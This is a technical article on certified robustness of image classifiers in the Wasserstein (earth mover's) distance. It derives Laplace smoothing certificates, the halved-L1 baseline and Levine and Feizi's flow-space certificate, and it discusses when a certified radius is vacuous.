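# When a certified Wasserstein robustness radius says more than a trivial bound

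## Wasserstein distance between images and what a certificate promises

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives it a different label. Ordinary gradient descent finds such changes easily, and defences against one attack method have tended to fail against the next. A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of the original, whatever method an attacker uses.

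Most work on certificates compares two images pixel by pixel, for instance by the largest change in any one pixel (the ℓ∞ distance) or by the sum of the changes over all pixels (the L1 distance). These distances ignore where the pixels are, but the Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, takes position into account. It measures how much brightness must move across the grid, and how far, to turn one image into the other. A certificate in this distance can be correct and still add nothing to the bound that a one-line inequality gives.

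### Measuring a change by the mass it moves

Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed the Wasserstein distance as a threat model for image classifiers, meaning a rule for which altered images an attacker may use. They compare it with the usual rules on an image of six pixels. Shifting the content one pixel to the right changes every pixel as much as possible, so the ℓ∞ distance is large, but the mass moves only one step. If all six pixels instead turn slightly greyer, no pixel changes much, but mass from the left has to move across half the image.

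The definition begins with normalisation. Take an image whose pixel values are all non-negative and divide each value by their total, so that the values sum to 1. The image x is now one unit of mass spread over a grid. A transport plan from x to another normalised image y is a table Π of non-negative numbers, in which Π_ij is the amount of mass that goes from pixel i to pixel j. Everything that leaves pixel i, including what stays put, must add up to x_i, and everything that arrives at pixel j must add up to y_j. If moving one unit of mass from i to j costs C_ij, then

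W1(x, y) = min over Π of Σ_ij Π_ij C_ij, subject to Σ_j Π_ij = x_i and Σ_i Π_ij = y_j.

The cost C_ij is the ground distance between the two pixel positions. The 1 in W1 means that the cost is the distance itself; the 2-Wasserstein distance uses its square. One common choice is the L1 ground distance, which counts steps along the grid, |i − i′| + |j − j′| for pixels in rows i and i′ and columns j and j′. The other is the L2 ground distance, which is the straight-line distance √((i − i′)² + (j − j′)²). On a flat grid, the L1 distance is at least the L2 distance and at most √2 times it. The two are equal for pixels in the same row, and the ratio reaches √2 for diagonal neighbours, where the distances are 2 and √2. The same bounds hold for the cost of a whole plan, and therefore for W1.

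That factor matters because the attack and the main certificate in this literature use different ground distances. Wong and colleagues attack with L2. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, prove their certificate for L1 and divide every radius by √2 so that it also holds for L2. This works because two images within ρ/√2 of each other under L2 are within ρ under L1. A radius reported without its ground distance is ambiguous by up to 41%.

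A W1 radius of 0.1 corresponds to moving 10% of the image's mass by one pixel, or 1% of it by ten pixels. Shifting the entire image sideways by one pixel gives a W1 distance of exactly 1, provided nothing falls off the edge. Moving all the mass by one pixel achieves this distance, and no plan can achieve a smaller one because the centre of mass has to move by a full pixel. A change of 0.1 is visually small, but it was enough for Wong and colleagues to reduce an ordinary classifier of small colour photographs to 3% accuracy.

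Normalisation also discards brightness, as Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*. They divided every pixel of the MNIST test images, a standard set of handwritten digits, by 30. The normalised images do not change, so W1 is zero, yet a classifier that Wong and colleagues had trained to withstand Wasserstein attacks mislabelled 86% of the dimmed digits. Hu, Salman and colleagues therefore allow only altered images that have the same total mass as the original and keep every pixel in its valid range from 0 to 1. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, also require equal mass. They leave the images unnormalised and set the attacker's budget at ε times the total mass of the image, so ε has the same unit as a radius on normalised images. Under either convention, dimming lies outside the threat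 model, so a W1 certificate gives no protection against it unless the classifier normalises its own input.

For colour images, all of these works allow mass to move within the red, green or blue channel but not between channels. Hu and colleagues normalise each channel separately and add the three distances, whereas Levine and Feizi normalise the three channels together, so that their total mass is 1. When the channels hold equal mass, the first convention gives three times the distance that the second gives for the same alteration. Radii for colour images from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking how each paper normalises.

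### What the proof establishes

*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) defines adversarial attacks and certification in terms of a W1 ball, the set of all normalised images within some W1 distance of a given image. An adversarial attack tries to compute one image in the ball with a different label. A certification method tries to prove that the ball contains no such image.

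The true robust radius is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the same classifier labels differently. It is usually unknown, and a certified radius is a lower bound on it. A certification method is sound if it never certifies more than the true robust radius, and complete if it always finds a proof when one exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes most scalable methods as "sound but incomplete". Such a method may decline to certify a ball around the input even when the ball contains no adversarial examples.

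Incompleteness is hard to avoid. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification of a neural network is NP-hard, so verifiers either use approximate bounds or need much more computation. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond moderate-sized networks of about 100,000 activations. A small certified radius alone therefore doesn't show whether the classifier is fragile at that input or the proof technique is too weak to prove otherwise.

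Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest *class-changing* input but does not show whether the current answer is right. If an attacker has already altered the image, the classifier may well return the wrong label with a valid certificate. This problem does not appear in academic experiments, because the experimenter knows the true labels and counts only correct answers.

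### Randomized smoothing and the Laplace certificate

The most relevant certificates here come from randomized smoothing, which needs no knowledge of the network's internals. The method starts with any base classifier, typically one trained on noisy images. To classify an input, it adds random noise to the input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. The certificate applies only to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the base classifier, which may still be fragile.

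Voting helps because the noise is much larger than the change an attacker wants to make. Noisy copies of an image and of a slightly altered version largely overlap, so the vote shares for the two cannot differ by much. If the leading class wins by a wide enough margin on the original image, it must also win on the altered one. The margin needed depends on the kind of noise. For Gaussian noise and straight-line (ℓ2) distance between images, Cohen and colleagues proved that the predicted class stays the same within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level, p is the probability that the base classifier returns the leading class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

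For the Wasserstein distance, the relevant noise is Laplace and the relevant distance is L1. The result goes back to *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which adapted it from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing individual records. Differential privacy requires that a small change to the database alter the probability of any given result by no more than a fixed factor. The paper treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records, so the same requirement becomes a statement about robustness to small changes in the image.

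The derivation takes only a few lines. Laplace noise with standard deviation σ has a density proportional to exp(−√2|z|/σ) in each coordinate. Move the centre of the noise by t in one coordinate, and the density at any point changes by a factor of at most exp(√2 t/σ). Over all coordinates the factors multiply, so a shift of total L1 size r changes the density by a factor of at most exp(√2 r/σ). The probability of any class can then rise or fall by no more than that factor. In the worst case the leading class loses the full factor while its closest rival gains it, which means that the leader is safe if it starts ahead by the square of the factor, exp(2√2 r/σ). The rival's probability cannot exceed 1 − p, and so the smoothed classifier's answer holds everywhere within L1 radius r if

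p ≥ exp(2√2 r/σ)(1 − p).

Solving for the radius gives r = (σ/2√2) ln(p/(1 − p)). The radius is 0.78σ when p = 0.9, 1.62σ when p = 0.99, and 2.44σ when p = 0.999. Larger radii thus require either near-unanimous votes or more noise, but more noise makes the votes less unanimous, and this tradeoff applies to every smoothing certificate.

The L1 distance in this condition is the sum of absolute changes over all coordinates of an image, not the L1 ground distance between pixel positions. The √2 in the exponent arises because a Laplace distribution's standard deviation is √2 times its scale, and is unrelated to the gap between ground distances. Lecuyer and colleagues include this factor when they define their noise but omit it from their later recipe for the largest certifiable attack, so using a standard deviation in that recipe gives radii √2 times larger than the proof supports. Levine and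 Feizi restate the result with the factor included and for an arbitrary vector. Because the coordinates need not be pixels, the result is useful for distances other than L1.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it by sampling, which makes the proof partly statistical. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues guesses the leading class from a small batch of noisy copies, then uses a second, larger batch to compute a lower confidence bound on p. This bound replaces the true value in the formula. If it does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Cohen and colleagues used 100 samples for the guess and 100,000 for the bound, at 99.9% confidence. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 and 10,000, at 95%. The lower confidence level weakens the guarantee, because the bound on p may be too high for as many as one image in twenty. The radius may still be true for those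 images, since the formula is conservative.

Sampling also caps the radius. Cohen and colleagues note that if all n samples return the same class, we can conclude only that p is at least α^(1/n), with an error probability of α. For 10,000 samples at 95% confidence, this lower bound is about 0.9997, so the Laplace formula gives a radius of at most 2.87σ in L1 distance, however robust the classifier is. A radius close to this cap reflects the number of samples at least as much as the classifier.

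### When a correct certificate is vacuous

Authors in this field use "vacuous" for different failings, and a certificate without one of them may still have another.

In the strictest sense, a trivial bound is one that rules nothing out. Wong and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered extending existing certified defences to the Wasserstein ball. Those defences compute the lowest and highest possible value of each pixel and propagate these intervals through the network layer by layer. But moving a small amount of mass between neighbouring pixels can empty or fill a single pixel, so even a small ball allows each pixel, taken by itself, to reach its minimum or maximum. The output intervals are then too wide to rule out any class, so the calculation is correct but certifies nothing.

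Levine and Feizi call their own certificate "nonvacuous" in a weaker sense, meaning that it reaches larger Wasserstein radii than a trivial bound does. That bound comes from halving the radius of an existing L1 certificate, which works because the L1 distance between two normalised images is at most twice their W1 distance. A new method that does no better than this adds nothing, even if its radii are positive and its proofs are sound. A method designed around transport must therefore beat the halved L1 radius, but a radius that does so may still be far too small to cover any alteration that an attacker would actually try.

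A radius can also be large when the classifier is useless. A classifier that returns the same label for every image has an infinite true robust radius because its answer never changes. Cullen and colleagues give a variant in which the leading class has a probability of 0.75 at every possible input, so every image receives a certificate, but none of the certificates is useful. The sampling cap does not prevent this, because it is a multiple of σ and a constant classifier loses no accuracy when σ increases. Raising σ can therefore make the classifier's certified radius arbitrarily large.

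This matters because a common summary statistic, the average certified radius, rewards it. The statistic averages the radius over the test set, counting each wrong answer as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved that a classifier which always predicts the same class can push this average above any given number, given enough samples. They also compared two classifiers in a toy case with two equally common classes, Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and 99.9% confidence. One always gives the same answer and is right half the time, while the other is right about every image, with p = 0.9 throughout.

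| Noise samples per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, classifier with p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of samples grows, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 samples. The average radii reported in two papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to robustness.

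Other statistics guard against this better. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. The median certified radius, which Levine and Feizi report, is the largest radius that at least half of the test images reach with the correct label. A constant classifier on ten equally common digits labels one image in ten correctly, so it has no median certified radius. However, the median does not measure what happens to the less robust half of the images, where a classifier can lose a good deal of accuracy while the median stays the same or even rises. The median should therefore also be reported with the accuracy.

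Accuracy and a baseline do not show how much robustness the proof has missed. Judging that requires an upper limit on any radius that could be certified. A successful attack supplies one, because the true robust radius cannot exceed the distance at which the label changed. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) makes this comparison for networks that predict a number instead of a class. For 82 inputs on which a gradient attack succeeded within its search limit, the attack needed on average 3.41 times the certified radius. Part of that gap may be slack in the certificate and part may be weakness in the attack, and the ratio does not separate the two. But the true radius must lie between the certified radius and the attack distance, a fairly narrow range that the certified radius alone could not establish.

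Even when a formula for the radius is proved "tight", the radius still needs to be compared with a ceiling. Cohen and colleagues proved that their Gaussian radius is the largest that can be certified from the class probabilities under noise alone, because just beyond it some base classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer. That worst-case classifier is linear. The network under test may be far more robust, and a proof that used more information about it could certify a larger radius. A W1 radius of 0.01 guarantees that an attacker who moves 1% of the mass by one pixel will not change the answer, but by itself it guarantees little else. To judge whether that radius is impressive, a reader needs the classifier's accuracy, the radius that a named baseline reaches on the same images, and a distance at which the answer is known to change or beyond which no certificate could go.

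## The baseline certificate from smoothing pixels

Levine and Feizi compare their certificate with a trivial bound, half of an L1 radius. This bound follows from the inequality ‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ 2·W1(x, x′), where ‖x − x′‖₁ is the L1 distance between two normalised images. An attacker with a small transport budget can therefore make only a small total change to the pixel values.

### Proof of the inequality

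Let Π be the cheapest transport plan from x to x′. The mass leaving pixel k adds up to x_k and the mass arriving there adds up to x′_k, so the change at that pixel is

x′_k − x_k = Σ_i Π_ik − Σ_j Π_kj.

The mass that stays put, Π_kk, appears once in each sum and cancels. It also costs nothing, so we can set it to zero without altering the equation or the cost of the plan. Let m be the total mass that remains in the table, which is the mass that actually changes pixel. Taking absolute values and adding over all pixels gives

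‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ Σ_k (mass arriving at k + mass leaving k) = 2m.

The factor of 2 arises because each unit of moved mass counts once where it leaves and once where it arrives.

Finally, two different pixels are at least 1 apart in any Lp ground distance, including L1 and L2, because the closest pairs are horizontal or vertical neighbours, which are exactly 1 apart. Since W1 multiplies the mass moved by the distance it travels, m ≤ W1(x, x′), and hence ‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ 2m ≤ 2·W1(x, x′).

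The result is a special case of an older one. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, proved that on any finite set of points

d_min · TV ≤ W1 ≤ diameter · TV.

Here d_min is the smallest distance between two distinct points, the diameter is the largest, and TV is the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. TV is also the least mass that any plan can move. On a pixel grid d_min is 1, so the left half is the inequality above.

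Levine and Feizi call their comparison a "trivial L1 upper bound on Wasserstein distance", which is easy to misread. Their formal statement correctly bounds the L1 distance from above, and therefore bounds W1 from below. To certify a Wasserstein ball, we need this direction, because it shows that every image in the ball also lies in the L1 ball where the label is already proved constant. An upper bound on W1, such as the right half of Gibbs and Su's result, shows only that images close in L1 are also close in W1, so it would turn a Wasserstein certificate into an L1 certificate instead.

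### From an L1 radius to a Wasserstein radius

Suppose a classifier's label is certified within L1 distance r of an image. Any image within Wasserstein distance r/2 of the original is also within L1 distance r, so the label is certified within a Wasserstein radius of r/2.

For Laplace noise on the pixels, halving the radius that Levine and Feizi take from Lecuyer and colleagues gives the baseline certificate:

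ρ = (σ/(4√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)).

With 10,000 samples at 95% confidence, this radius cannot exceed 1.43σ. The formula holds for both the L1 and the L2 ground distance because neighbouring pixels are 1 apart under both. It therefore doesn't require the further division by √2 that Levine and Feizi need for their own certificate under L2.

These radii are small because σ has to be small. A normalised MNIST image has a total mass of 1 spread over 784 pixels, so the average pixel value is 0.0013. At σ = 0.01, the absolute values of the noise add up to about 5.5 on average, yet the baseline could certify a Wasserstein radius of at most 0.0143, equivalent to moving 1.43% of the mass by one pixel.

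### Where the inequality is tight and where it is slack

Levine and Feizi show that the inequality cannot be improved in general. If all the mass starts on one pixel and half of it moves to the pixel below, the first pixel loses 0.5 and the second gains 0.5, so the L1 distance is 1. The transport cost is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is half the L1 distance.

If the same half of the mass moves D pixels along a row instead, the L1 distance is still 1 but W1 is D/2. The inequality then overstates the L1 distance by a factor of D. In general,

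W1(x, x′) = ½‖x − x′‖₁ × (average distance moved),

where the average is over the mass that moves in a cheapest plan that leaves in place whatever the two images have in common. Such a plan always exists. If a pixel both receives and sends mass, we can send the incoming mass straight to its next destination, and by the triangle inequality this costs no more. The baseline amounts to replacing the average distance by 1, its smallest possible value.

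The inequality can also be loose for a one-pixel shift. If a horizontal bar of ten equally bright pixels moves one pixel to the right, nine of the ten pixels stay lit, so the L1 distance is only 0.2, but W1 is 1. The inequality is loose by a factor of ten because the shift is equivalent to moving the pixel at the left end of the bar to just past the right end, ten pixels away.

The greatest possible slack is the diameter of the image, which for 28 × 28 pixels is 54 under the L1 ground distance and about 38 under L2. The slack also grows with resolution. If each pixel becomes a 2 × 2 block, the same movement across the picture covers twice as many pixels, so W1 doubles while the L1 distance between the images stays the same.

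### What the baseline wastes

The baseline certificate covers moving a given amount of mass any distance, although the Wasserstein size of an attack grows with how far the mass moves. On a 28 × 28 image with the L1 ground distance, an L1 radius of 0.02 gives a certified Wasserstein radius of 0.01.

| Distance moved | Mass the attacker can afford to move | Mass the L1 certificate allows to move | W1 cost of moving all that mass |
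|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 1% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10 pixels | 0.1% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 54 pixels (corner to corner) | 0.019% | 1% | 0.54 |

The classifier therefore has to withstand some changes with a Wasserstein distance 54 times its certified radius. These may well be harder to withstand than the ones the attacker is allowed to make, since moving 1% of the ink across a digit can add a visible mark, whereas moving it one pixel only blurs an edge.

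The L1 ball also includes vectors that are not valid images, such as those with negative pixel values, and images whose total mass has changed. Wegel and colleagues describe a similar waste in flow-based certificates, writing that "we certify unnecessarily much" if we include flows that lead to no real image. An L1 certificate for pixels has this problem and also ignores distance.

Ignoring distance also limits the radius the baseline can certify. The L1 distance between two normalised images is at most 2, which occurs when all the mass moves from one set of pixels to a separate set. A baseline radius of 1 would require an L1 radius of 2, and the classifier would have to give every image the same label. So the baseline cannot certify a useful classifier against a one-pixel shift of the whole image, which has a W1 distance of 1.

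The limit is even lower for typical images. The average of two images is at most 1 from each in L1. If two images with different labels both had a baseline radius of at least 0.5, their average would need to have both labels, which is impossible. All images with a baseline radius of at least 0.5 must therefore share one label, so with ten equally common classes the median certified radius must be below 0.5. This holds for any L1 certificate, whatever the noise or network.

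### The case for using it as a yardstick

The baseline is sound and easy to compute. It uses an existing L1 certificate, adds no assumptions about the network and holds for every Lp ground distance. It ignores only how far the mass moves, so comparing a Wasserstein method with it is a natural test of whether the method makes good use of pixel positions.

Adding noise in a different space produces a different smoothed classifier, so a larger radius may come from a better conversion, from a base classifier that performs better under the new noise, or from both. For a fair comparison, the two methods should at least use comparable networks and the same number of samples, and each should use its own best noise level at a similar accuracy.

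### The case against it

One weakness is that Levine and Feizi's baseline is lower than a free baseline needs to be. The Laplace formula allows the leading class to lose the full factor exp(√2 r/σ) while its rival gains the same factor. But the leader keeps its majority as long as all the other classes together stay below one half. Their combined probability starts at 1 − p and can grow by at most that factor, so it is enough that

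(1 − p) exp(√2 r/σ) ≤ ½.

Solving for r gives an L1 radius of (σ/√2) ln(1/(2(1 − p))). *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) credits this radius to Teng and colleagues and shows that it is the largest that can be certified from p alone. It is never smaller than the baseline radius and approaches twice that radius as p approaches 1. The improvement requires no new network, noise or samples.

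Gaussian noise gives another baseline. Moving mass m changes the image by at most √2·m in ℓ2 distance, with equality when all of it moves from one pixel to one other. So ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ √2·W1(x, x′), and the Gaussian ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p) gives a Wasserstein radius of σΦ⁻¹(p)/√2. The table compares these options with uniform noise, for which Yang and colleagues give an L1 radius of 2√3σ(p − ½). Its entries are Wasserstein radii in units of σ.

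| Noise on pixels and conversion | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, formula used by Levine and Feizi | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| Laplace, tight formula | 0.57 | 1.38 | 2.20 |
| Uniform, L1 radius halved | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gaussian, ℓ2 radius divided by √2 | 0.91 | 1.64 | 2.19 |

A network may reach a different p under each kind of noise at the same σ, so the table does not show which noise is best. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on L1 robustness, uniform noise did best. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they certified 51% of test images to an L1 radius of 1.5 with uniform noise, compared with 24% using Laplace noise and the tight formula.

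That result is strong enough to change whether the certificate counts as nonvacuous on CIFAR-10. The radius of 1.5 applies to unnormalised images, which have 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. To convert it to a Wasserstein radius, we divide it by the image's total mass and then by 2. This gives about 0.00049 for an image of medium brightness and 0.00024 for a completely white image, which is the worst case. Both are larger than 0.00022, the largest median radius that Levine and Feizi obtained on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to flows, under the L2 ground distance.

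Levine and Feizi did not make this comparison because they reported baseline radii only for MNIST. The comparison means that their certificate is nonvacuous relative to a particular Laplace baseline, but not relative to every halved L1 radius. It does not show that adding noise to pixels is better than adding it to flows, since the networks differ and flow smoothing could also use a better L1 certificate.

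*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) further improved L1 certificates by replacing added noise with random cuts. For each pixel, the method draws a cut point uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the strength of the smoothing. When λ is at least 0.5, the cut divides the range of pixel values into at most two intervals, and the classifier receives only the midpoint of the interval that contains the pixel. Two images give the classifier different inputs only if a cut falls between their values at some pixel. This happens with probability at most ‖x − x′‖₁/(2λ), so no class probability can change by more than that.

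This argument does not require the cuts at different pixels to be independent, so one random number can determine all of them. When pixel values come in fixed steps, as in ordinary image files, Levine and Feizi can try every possible cut and compute the vote exactly, which removes the sampling error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they reported substantially larger L1 radii than earlier work. Halving a radius from this exact method gives a Wasserstein guarantee only against altered images whose pixel values use the same steps, whereas the usual Wasserstein attacker may move any fraction of a step. The randomized version does not have this restriction.

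*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher L1 certified accuracy than the Laplace and uniform methods above on both datasets. Its method estimates the effect of the noise using a locally linearised version of the network, so its halved radii are sound only if this approximation does not overstate p. Anyone claiming nonvacuity should therefore state which L1 certificate the baseline uses, including the noise and the formula.

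However, better L1 certificates are unlikely to make the baseline large. Yang and colleagues proved that a smoothing certificate based on p alone cannot reach an L1 radius that grows with the number of pixels unless the smoothed classifier can no longer tell distant images apart. They also found L1 radii of the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But the total mass of an image grows with the number of pixels. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so at equal average brightness the same L1 radius converts to a Wasserstein radius 49 times smaller.

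A radius can beat this baseline and still be too small to be useful. A method that doubled the 0.00049 above would certify about 0.001, roughly a hundredth of the 0.1 that Wong and colleagues allowed their attack on CIFAR-10. Papers normalise colour channels differently, which could change this ratio by a factor of three, but the certified radius would still be at least thirty times too small to rule out the attack.

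## Smoothing in the space of flows between pixels

The baseline certificate is weak because the L1 distance between two images does not depend on how far the mass moves. Levine and Feizi keep the L1 certificate but apply it to flows, the amounts of mass that pass between each pair of neighbouring pixels when an image changes. Moving mass ten pixels changes ten flows, so the sum of the absolute changes is the transport cost. These flows are unrelated to normalizing flows or optical flow.

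### One row of pixels

The idea is simplest for n pixels in a single row. Let δ_i be the net mass that crosses the boundary between pixel i and pixel i + 1, positive if it goes right and negative if it goes left. Each pixel gains what crosses its left boundary and loses what crosses its right boundary, so

x′_i = x_i + δ_(i−1) − δ_i, with δ_0 = δ_n = 0.

Adding up the first i of these equations cancels every flow except the last and leaves

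δ_i = (x_1 + … + x_i) − (x′_1 + … + x′_i).

The flow across a boundary is therefore the difference between two cumulative sums, and the two images determine it uniquely.

These flows also give the Wasserstein distance. A unit of mass that moves D pixels crosses D boundaries, so the cost of a transport plan is the total mass crossing in both directions, summed over all boundaries. At least |δ_i| must cross boundary i. A plan that keeps the mass in its original left-to-right order never moves mass both ways across the same boundary, so it achieves this minimum at every boundary. Therefore W1(x, x′) = Σ_i |δ_i|, the L1 norm of the flows.

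For example, take an image of three pixels that changes from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Altered image | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Cumulative sum, original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cumulative sum, altered | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Flow across the right boundary | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

The two flows are 0.2 each, so W1 is 0.4, which is the 0.2 of the mass that moves times the two pixels it travels. The L1 distance between the images is also 0.4, and half of it is only 0.2. Comparing the images pixel by pixel doesn't count the 0.2 of the mass that passes through the middle pixel, because that pixel's value stays the same.

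To give each image coordinates based on flows, Levine and Feizi fix a reference image and record the flow from it to each image. If the reference has all its mass on the first pixel, the flow across a boundary is the mass to the right of that boundary. The original image above has coordinates (0.5, 0.2) and the altered one has (0.7, 0.4). They differ by 0.2 in each coordinate, so their L1 distance is 0.4, the same as W1. For images with one row, a Wasserstein certificate is therefore an L1 certificate in these coordinates with the same radius.

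### From a row to a grid

An image with n rows and m columns has (n − 1)m boundaries between vertical neighbours and n(m − 1) between horizontal ones. Let v_ij be the net mass passing down from pixel (i, j) and h_ij the net mass passing right from it. A flow δ is the list of all these numbers, and flow space is the set of all flows. For a 28 × 28 MNIST image, flow space has 1,512 dimensions, almost twice the number of pixels.

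The map Δ applies a flow to an image:

Δ(x, δ)_ij = x_ij + v_(i−1)j − v_ij + h_i(j−1) − h_ij,

where the flows across the outer edge of the image are zero. Wegel and colleagues write the map as x + Aδ, where A is a fixed matrix. Each of its columns has one entry of −1, for the pixel that the mass leaves, and one of +1, for the pixel that it enters. This form shows that every flow preserves the total mass. It also shows that flows add:

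Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′).

Applying one flow and then another gives the same image as applying their sum.

It is less obvious on a grid that flows between neighbours are enough to compute W1, since a transport plan may send mass directly between any two pixels. Ling and Okada proved this in *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison* (2007), while seeking a faster way to compare histograms in computer vision. They replaced the usual optimisation over all pairs of positions with a smaller linear program that minimises the total mass passed between adjacent positions. The net mass leaving each position must equal the amount by which the first histogram exceeds the second there. For an MNIST image, the transport table has 614,656 entries, while the smaller program has 3,024 variables, one for each direction across each boundary between pixels.

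Ling and Okada prove that the two programs have the same minimum under the L1 ground distance by showing that neither can be larger than the other:

- Any transport plan can be turned into neighbour flows at the same cost. Moving mass three columns right and two rows down costs 5 per unit, and so do five single steps along a path between the same pixels.
- Any set of neighbour flows can be turned into a transport plan at no greater cost. Wherever a pixel both receives and sends mass, a direct move costs no more, as in the analysis of the baseline's slack. Each such replacement removes at least one flow, so the process ends.

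Levine and Feizi then subtract the two opposite flows across each boundary, leaving one signed number. This cannot raise the cost, because |a − b| is at most a + b when a and b are non-negative. The result is their Lemma 1:

W1(x, x′) = min ‖δ‖₁ over all flows δ with Δ(x, δ) = x′.

The ground distance has to be L1. Under L2, a diagonal neighbour is √2 away, but the horizontal and vertical steps that replace the diagonal move have a total length of 2.

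### Many flows lead to the same image

Lemma 1 needs a minimum because the flow between two images on a grid is not unique. Suppose 0.1 of the mass moves from the top-left pixel of a 2 × 2 block to the top-right pixel. Moving it directly gives a flow of norm 0.1, while moving it down, right and up gives a flow of norm 0.3. The difference between these flows is a loop around the block, in which each pixel receives as much mass as it sends. A 28 × 28 image has 27² = 729 such blocks, so each image corresponds to a 729-dimensional family of flows from the reference.

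Two representations of nearby images can therefore be far apart in flow space. In two dimensions, Levine and Feizi describe the flow norm as an upper bound on W1, since any flow joining two images has a norm at least as large as the W1 distance between them. As with the baseline, this upper bound alone would not be enough for certification. A certificate also needs a short flow to every image that is close in W1. The other half of Lemma 1 guarantees this, because some flow has a norm equal to the W1 distance.

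One short flow is enough because the classifier receives only the image, which is the same for every flow that represents it. Adding the same noise to each of these flows also gives the same distribution of noisy images. If the smoothed classifier keeps its label at the nearest representation of an altered image, it keeps that label at every other representation too. Wegel and colleagues prove that, for any L1 certification method, random or not, certifying an L1 ball around any one flow that represents an image certifies the Wasserstein ball of the same radius around the image.

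### The certificate

Levine and Feizi add independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow. The smoothed classifier then returns the most frequent label over the noisy images Δ(x, δ). Let p_i(x) be the probability that the base classifier returns class i on such an image. Their Theorem 1 says that if

p_i(x) ≥ exp(2√2 ρ/σ) · p_j(x) for every other class j,

then no other class has a higher probability than i at any normalised image within Wasserstein distance ρ of x, under the L1 ground distance.

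To prove this, take an altered image x̃ with W1(x, x̃) ≤ ρ, and let δ* be the shortest flow from x to x̃. By Lemma 1 its L1 norm is at most ρ. Because flows add, a noisy copy of the altered image is

Δ(x̃, δ) = Δ(x, δ* + δ).

A noisy copy of x̃ is therefore a noisy copy of x with the centre of the noise shifted by δ*. This shift has an L1 norm of at most ρ, so the Laplace certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues applies unchanged and gives the condition in the theorem.

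Levine and Feizi's proof assigns flow coordinates to every image relative to a uniform grey reference, but the reference cancels out and does not affect the radius. Using the certificate does not require finding δ* or solving a linear program. For each noisy copy of an MNIST digit, the procedure normalises the image, draws 1,512 Laplace values, applies Δ and runs the network. This takes about as long as adding noise to pixels, because nearly all the time goes into running the network.

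As in the baseline, Levine and Feizi estimate only the top-class probability p and use 1 − p as a bound on every rival. Solving for the radius gives

ρ = (σ/(2√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)) under the L1 ground distance.

They call σ a "parameter" of the Laplace distribution when they define the noise, but use it as the standard deviation in the theorem and the colour version of the result. Software libraries usually take the scale, σ/√2, as input, so someone who enters σ instead adds noise with √2 times the intended standard deviation. The certificate would still be valid, but its radius would be smaller than the proof allows.

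### Converting to straight-line distance

To cover attacks measured with the L2 ground distance, Levine and Feizi divide this radius by √2, which gives

ρ₂ = (σ/4) ln(p/(1 − p)) under the L2 ground distance.

In the published version of their paper, Levine and Feizi refer to a formal proof of this step in the appendix. At σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.0162 under L1 and 0.0115 under L2, while the baseline gives 0.0081 under both. With 10,000 samples at 95% confidence, the procedure can return a radius of at most 2.03σ under L2.

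Dividing by √2 is necessary only for attacks that move mass diagonally. The two ground distances are equal along a row or a column, so the larger radius still applies to mass that moves that way. Levine and Feizi use only horizontal and vertical flows. Adding flows between diagonal neighbours would recover most of the loss. If these flows count √2 times as much as the others and have noise of standard deviation σ/√2, the same proof works. Distances along the enlarged grid exceed straight-line distances by at most 8.2%, so the divisor would fall from 1.414 to 1.082. But a pixel away from the edges would then have 50% more noise variance, which could lower p enough to cancel the gain.

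### Where the factors of 2 and √2 come from

For the same p and σ, the flow certificate is exactly twice the baseline under the L1 ground distance:

(σ/(2√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)) ÷ (σ/(4√2)) ln(p/(1 − p)) = 2.

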